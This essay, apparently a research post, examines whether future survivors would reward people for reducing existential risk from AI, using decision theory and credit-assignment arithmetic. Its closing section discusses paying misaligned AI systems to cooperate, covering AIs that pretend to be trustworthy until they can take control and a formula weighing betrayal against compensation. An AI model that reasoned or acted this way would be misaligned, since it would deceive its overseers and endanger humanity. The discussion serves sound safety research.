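Kwa would have felt better if an AI company, a government or anyone else with substantial control over the future had ever mentioned paying for past impact at a serious rate. The rate Kwa had in mind was at least 10⁻⁸, or one hundred-millionth, of all future resources for each microdoom averted. A microdoom is one chance in a million of existential catastrophe, so nobody can avert more than a million of them, which would mean taking the risk from certainty to zero. The bill for that would be

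1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01, or 1% of everything.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how little of the universe AI might leave to humanity, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. Kwa's rate is therefore 40 galaxies per microdoom. A career that averted 10 microdooms, the lowest earlier estimate for one more safety worker, would earn 400 galaxies. The researcher, the organisation and the funder who cut the risk from 10% to 4% averted 60,000 microdooms, so they would share 2.4 million galaxies, or 0.06% of the total.

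A society could afford to reward those who helped. According to *Open Thread 415*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, charity redistributes about 2% of income in the United States and the government about 25%. But most of that money does not reward past achievements, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that even prestigious prizes were a tiny percentage of anything. Habryka's 70% also leaves Kwa's question unanswered, because "a decent amount" could be far less than 1%.

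The 1% ceiling also depends on how the survivors divide the credit. If they rewarded each contributor for counterfactual impact, the researcher, the organisation and the funder could together claim 15 percentage points of risk reduction, and the total reward would rise from 0.06% to 0.15% of the universe. If a thousand people had each been essential to the same six-point reduction, each could claim all 60,000 microdooms, and together they would be owed 60% of the universe. To keep the total reward below 1%, the survivors would need a rule that makes the contributors' shares of credit add up to the actual reduction, such as the Shapley value.

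### A reward that nobody promised

Kwa's other reason for pessimism was that a reward works as an incentive only if both sides believe in it, as they do in property rights. Nobody has promised to pay for averted microdooms. By the time the survivors decide whether to pay, the work will be finished and they will be safe, so it is not obvious what they would gain by paying.

Suppose that the survivors in the invented case value every galaxy equally and count whatever they pay out as lost. Before the danger, a policy of paying looks like a bargain. It costs 0.06% of the future in the 96 worlds out of 100 that survive, which is worth it if the hope of payment lowers the risk by more than

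0.96 × 0.0006 = 0.000576, or 576 microdooms.

That is less than 1% of the 60,000 microdooms the work averted. But once the danger has passed, paying no longer seems to achieve anything.

Philosophers study this kind of conflict through Newcomb's problem. A being that almost always predicts people correctly offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Three theories give advice:

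- Causal decision theory tells you to choose the act with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so you take both.
- Functional decision theory tells you to choose as though you were setting the result of your reasoning everywhere it occurs, including inside the being's prediction. You take only the closed box, and almost always find $1 million.
- Updateless decision theory tells you to follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned anything about your situation, which is again to take only the closed box.

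In the case of past impact, the survivors are like the person choosing between boxes, and today's researchers are like the predictor. If researchers can predict that the survivors will reward them, they may work harder, and more civilisations will survive. Survivors who follow causal decision theory would keep the galaxies unless they had some other reason to reward the researchers. Those who follow either of the other theories might reward them, because doing so is part of the policy that helped to save their civilisation.

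Habryka was very confident that wiser people will reject any theory that rules out such incentives, and compared this to expecting them to accept evolution. Another participant replied that being smart isn't the same as being good at philosophy. This participant added that even if causal decision theory is wrong, nobody can yet do the calculation for a human dealing with a superintelligence, and that under the right theory such rewards might give people today practically no incentive. Habryka thought this possible but unlikely.

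In remarks collected in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, no longer fully endorses it either, though he still thinks it better than any other specific approach he knows. In a discussion of a different scheme, he also saw no way for people today to bind their later selves after superintelligence arrives. Someone replied that a child who solemnly vows to spend a hundred-millionth of their adult wealth on action figures would probably keep the vow. Kwa proposed the same fraction for a single microdoom. But Wei Dai expected such a fraction to matter much more to future people who have a moral use for every galaxy than to people today, who soon run out of good things to buy.

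The argument for rewarding those who helped is weakest where it assumes that researchers can predict what the survivors will do. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is nearly always right, whereas researchers today know almost nothing about who will control the future or how they will reason. If researchers would estimate a 70% chance of a reward whether or not the survivors were really going to give one, the survivors' decision has no influence on them. That estimate may still lead a researcher to work harder, but a civilisation that never rewards anyone gets the same benefit.

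Survivors who give rewards only to create incentives would also have no reason to reward an altruist who would have done the work for nothing. They would reward only the mercenary, even though the altruist's work averted just as many microdooms. Survivors who care about what people deserve might instead reward the altruist and leave out the mercenary.

The survivors could reward those who helped out of gratitude or a sense of fairness, which doesn't depend on any of these theories. Habryka made a similar point about workplaces, saying it would seem mildly sociopathic to refuse to reward good work because it was a one-off. Others answered that employers reward work to protect their reputation and keep their staff, and one said they had never heard of an employer rewarding a former employee for past work. The duty to the past is also disputed. A contributor to *What we owe the past*, a discussion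 on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it far from obvious that future people should respect the preferences of people today.

Even rewards that people believed in could encourage bad choices. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined someone choosing between two plans. The first gives this person a 10% chance of saving the world, and otherwise everyone dies. The second gives someone else a 15% chance of saving it. A selfish person who expects to be rewarded for saving the world will choose the first plan, although it makes survival less likely, because nobody will be left to punish them if it fails. The survivors could remove this temptation by judging the choice on what the person knew at the time. The first plan adds 50,000 microdooms compared with the second, so it would earn nothing even if it succeeded.

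The commenter also suggested a fairly low cap on rewards, so that saving the world would earn about the same reward as being among the most helpful 1% of people. The cap would weaken the incentive less than it might seem, because few people would work much harder for 400 galaxies than for one.

### What a better historian could find out

Habryka expects future investigators to learn both what people did and whether it helped, but they have a much better chance of learning what people did. Researchers leave emails, drafts, code and chat logs. A superintelligent historian could read them all, notice which accounts copied one another, and interview everyone still alive. With enough private messages, it could often infer people's motives too. But even a superintelligence couldn't recover evidence that no longer exists. For example, nobody recorded what Arkhipov said to Savitsky on the tower of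 B-59, and both men are dead.

To find out whether the work helped, investigators would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They might be able to do this much better than we can when studying how AI systems behave. If they had the original training data, they could retrain the models of the 2020s with and without a particular safeguard, then run thousands of copies in a sealed environment to see what each version did. That would supply much of what assessors lack today, namely a well-tested account of how a training method leads to dangerous behaviour.

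People would be harder to model. Whether a rival laboratory would have found the same safeguard six months later depends on what its staff would have read, who they would have hired and what their managers would have approved. A superintelligence might give a well-founded probability, but if a chance conversation could have changed the outcome, there is no more definite answer to find.

Even complete knowledge of both worlds would not determine the rewards. In the invented case, everyone knows what each possible group of contributors would have achieved. At Kwa's rate, the researcher would receive 2.4 million galaxies if rewarded for counterfactual impact, or one million if rewarded by Shapley value. The facts are the same either way, so the survivors would have to decide which rule is fair or which gives better incentives. A superintelligence might have a good argument for one of them, but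 it could not settle the choice from historical records alone.

### Running history again

Investigators could estimate what would have happened without a contributor by simulating the past in detail, once with that person and once without. *very accurate ancestor simulation*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is technically feasible, that the minds of the dead are recoverable and that such a simulation could be ethical. These claims are speculative. Even if they are true, investigators could check only the run that follows real history against the evidence, as with the models of the ozone layer. A simulation could match every surviving document and still be wrong about how people would have behaved without the contributor.

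Investigators would have to run each version many times and compare how often the catastrophe happened, because small accidents could make any two runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the contributor. A career that averts 10 microdooms lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the risk is about 4%, investigators would need roughly three billion histories with the person and three billion without to distinguish that change from chance at the usual 95% level. About 240 million of those histories would end in the catastrophe.

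Ryan Meservey asked Habryka about the ethics of this, since whoever ran a simulation detailed enough to make the simulated people conscious would have moral duties towards them. Habryka thought it was acceptable for simulated people to suffer a bit for the sake of the long-term future, but he wasn't totally confident and expected to be much wiser before having to decide. He added that if exact simulations turned out to be a bad idea, there would be other ways to find out who was responsible.

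A simulation built to count catastrophes would cause more than "a bit" of suffering. If the simulated people are conscious and the catastrophe kills them all, measuring the effect of one career would kill hundreds of millions of times as many people as the real catastrophe would have. Investigators could avoid this by simulating institutions and technologies without conscious minds, but they would then be relying on assumptions about how people behave. The more of the past they leave out, the more their simulation resembles existing forecasting models.

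### Promising payment to AI systems

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* applies the idea of later payment to AI systems. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want. It may pretend to be trustworthy until it, or a more powerful successor, can take control. The proposal is to promise such systems a great deal of whatever they want, delivered once humanity is safe, if they cooperate with humans when they could have helped a takeover. The argument is that by then people will have solved alignment and become so rich that they can easily check which systems cooperated and pay them.

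People can sometimes train an AI to cooperate by rewarding it as soon as it does so, but this fails if they can't detect betrayal until it is too late. It also fails for confessions, because training a model to admit that it is misaligned would teach it to say so whether or not it was true. The proposal would instead offer a confessing AI an immediate benefit it can't misuse, such as time to run on a secure computer.

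The proposal includes a formula for when the promise will work. Let C be the value the AI places on the compensation and T the value it places on a takeover. Let p be the probability that humans stay in control even if this AI betrays them, and d the amount by which its betrayal raises the chance of a takeover. If it gets nothing after an unsuccessful betrayal, it should cooperate when

C × p > (T − C) × d.

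Suppose that C is 20, T is 100, p is 90% and d is one percentage point. The left side is 18 and the right side is 0.8, so the AI should cooperate, even if it sees only a 6% chance that people will keep their promise. But if its betrayal would cut humans' chance of staying in control from 90% to 10%, the left side is 2 and the right side is 64. The promise therefore works best on systems too weak to decide the outcome alone, a limitation noted in the proposal. Other AIs may also offer rewards for help with a takeover, which would make cooperation less attractive.

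The decision theories that support rewarding people could weaken this promise. If an AI reasons that thousands of similar systems will make the same choice for the same reasons, it may treat its decision as deciding for all of them. That makes d much larger than the effect of one system acting alone. The proposal therefore suggests making AI systems' decisions less correlated.

The proposal's main advantage over Habryka's forecast is that the promise is made in advance. Companies could put it in writing, set money aside and build a track record by paying the systems that confess early. None of this would force future people to hand over resources to an AI whose goals they dislike, and by the proposal's own account, a robust commitment would be hard to make. But an AI could point to evidence that someone intends to pay. Kwa looked for a comparable statement addressed to people but had not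 found one.

Checking would also be easier because the reward is for conduct. Investigators would need to establish that a system had goals of its own, had a real opportunity to help a takeover and chose not to. If the developer had kept the model and its logs, investigators could study the system and run it again in the same situation. They would not have to know how much the system lowered the risk, or divide the credit for that reduction among the system, its developers and everyone else.
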